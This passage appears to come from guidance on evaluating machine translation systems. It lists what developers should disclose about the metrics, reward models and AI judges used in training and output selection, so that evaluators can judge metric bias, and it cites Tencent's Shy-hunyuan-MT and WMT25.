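- every metric, reward model and AI judge that they used to filter data, train the model, tune its settings, decide when to stop or choose outputs, with the exact version of each;
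- the number of candidates or checkpoints from which they selected;
- any models whose outputs they used as training data, and any metrics they know to have influenced those models.

Tencent's paper on Shy-hunyuan-MT gave the formula for its reward, which let readers compare it with the metrics in WMT25's automatic ranking. A developer's list of the metrics used in training will often be incomplete, because a developer who builds on someone else's model may not know how its creators filtered their data. An evaluator who cannot find out should assume that common metrics such as COMET may have influenced the training.
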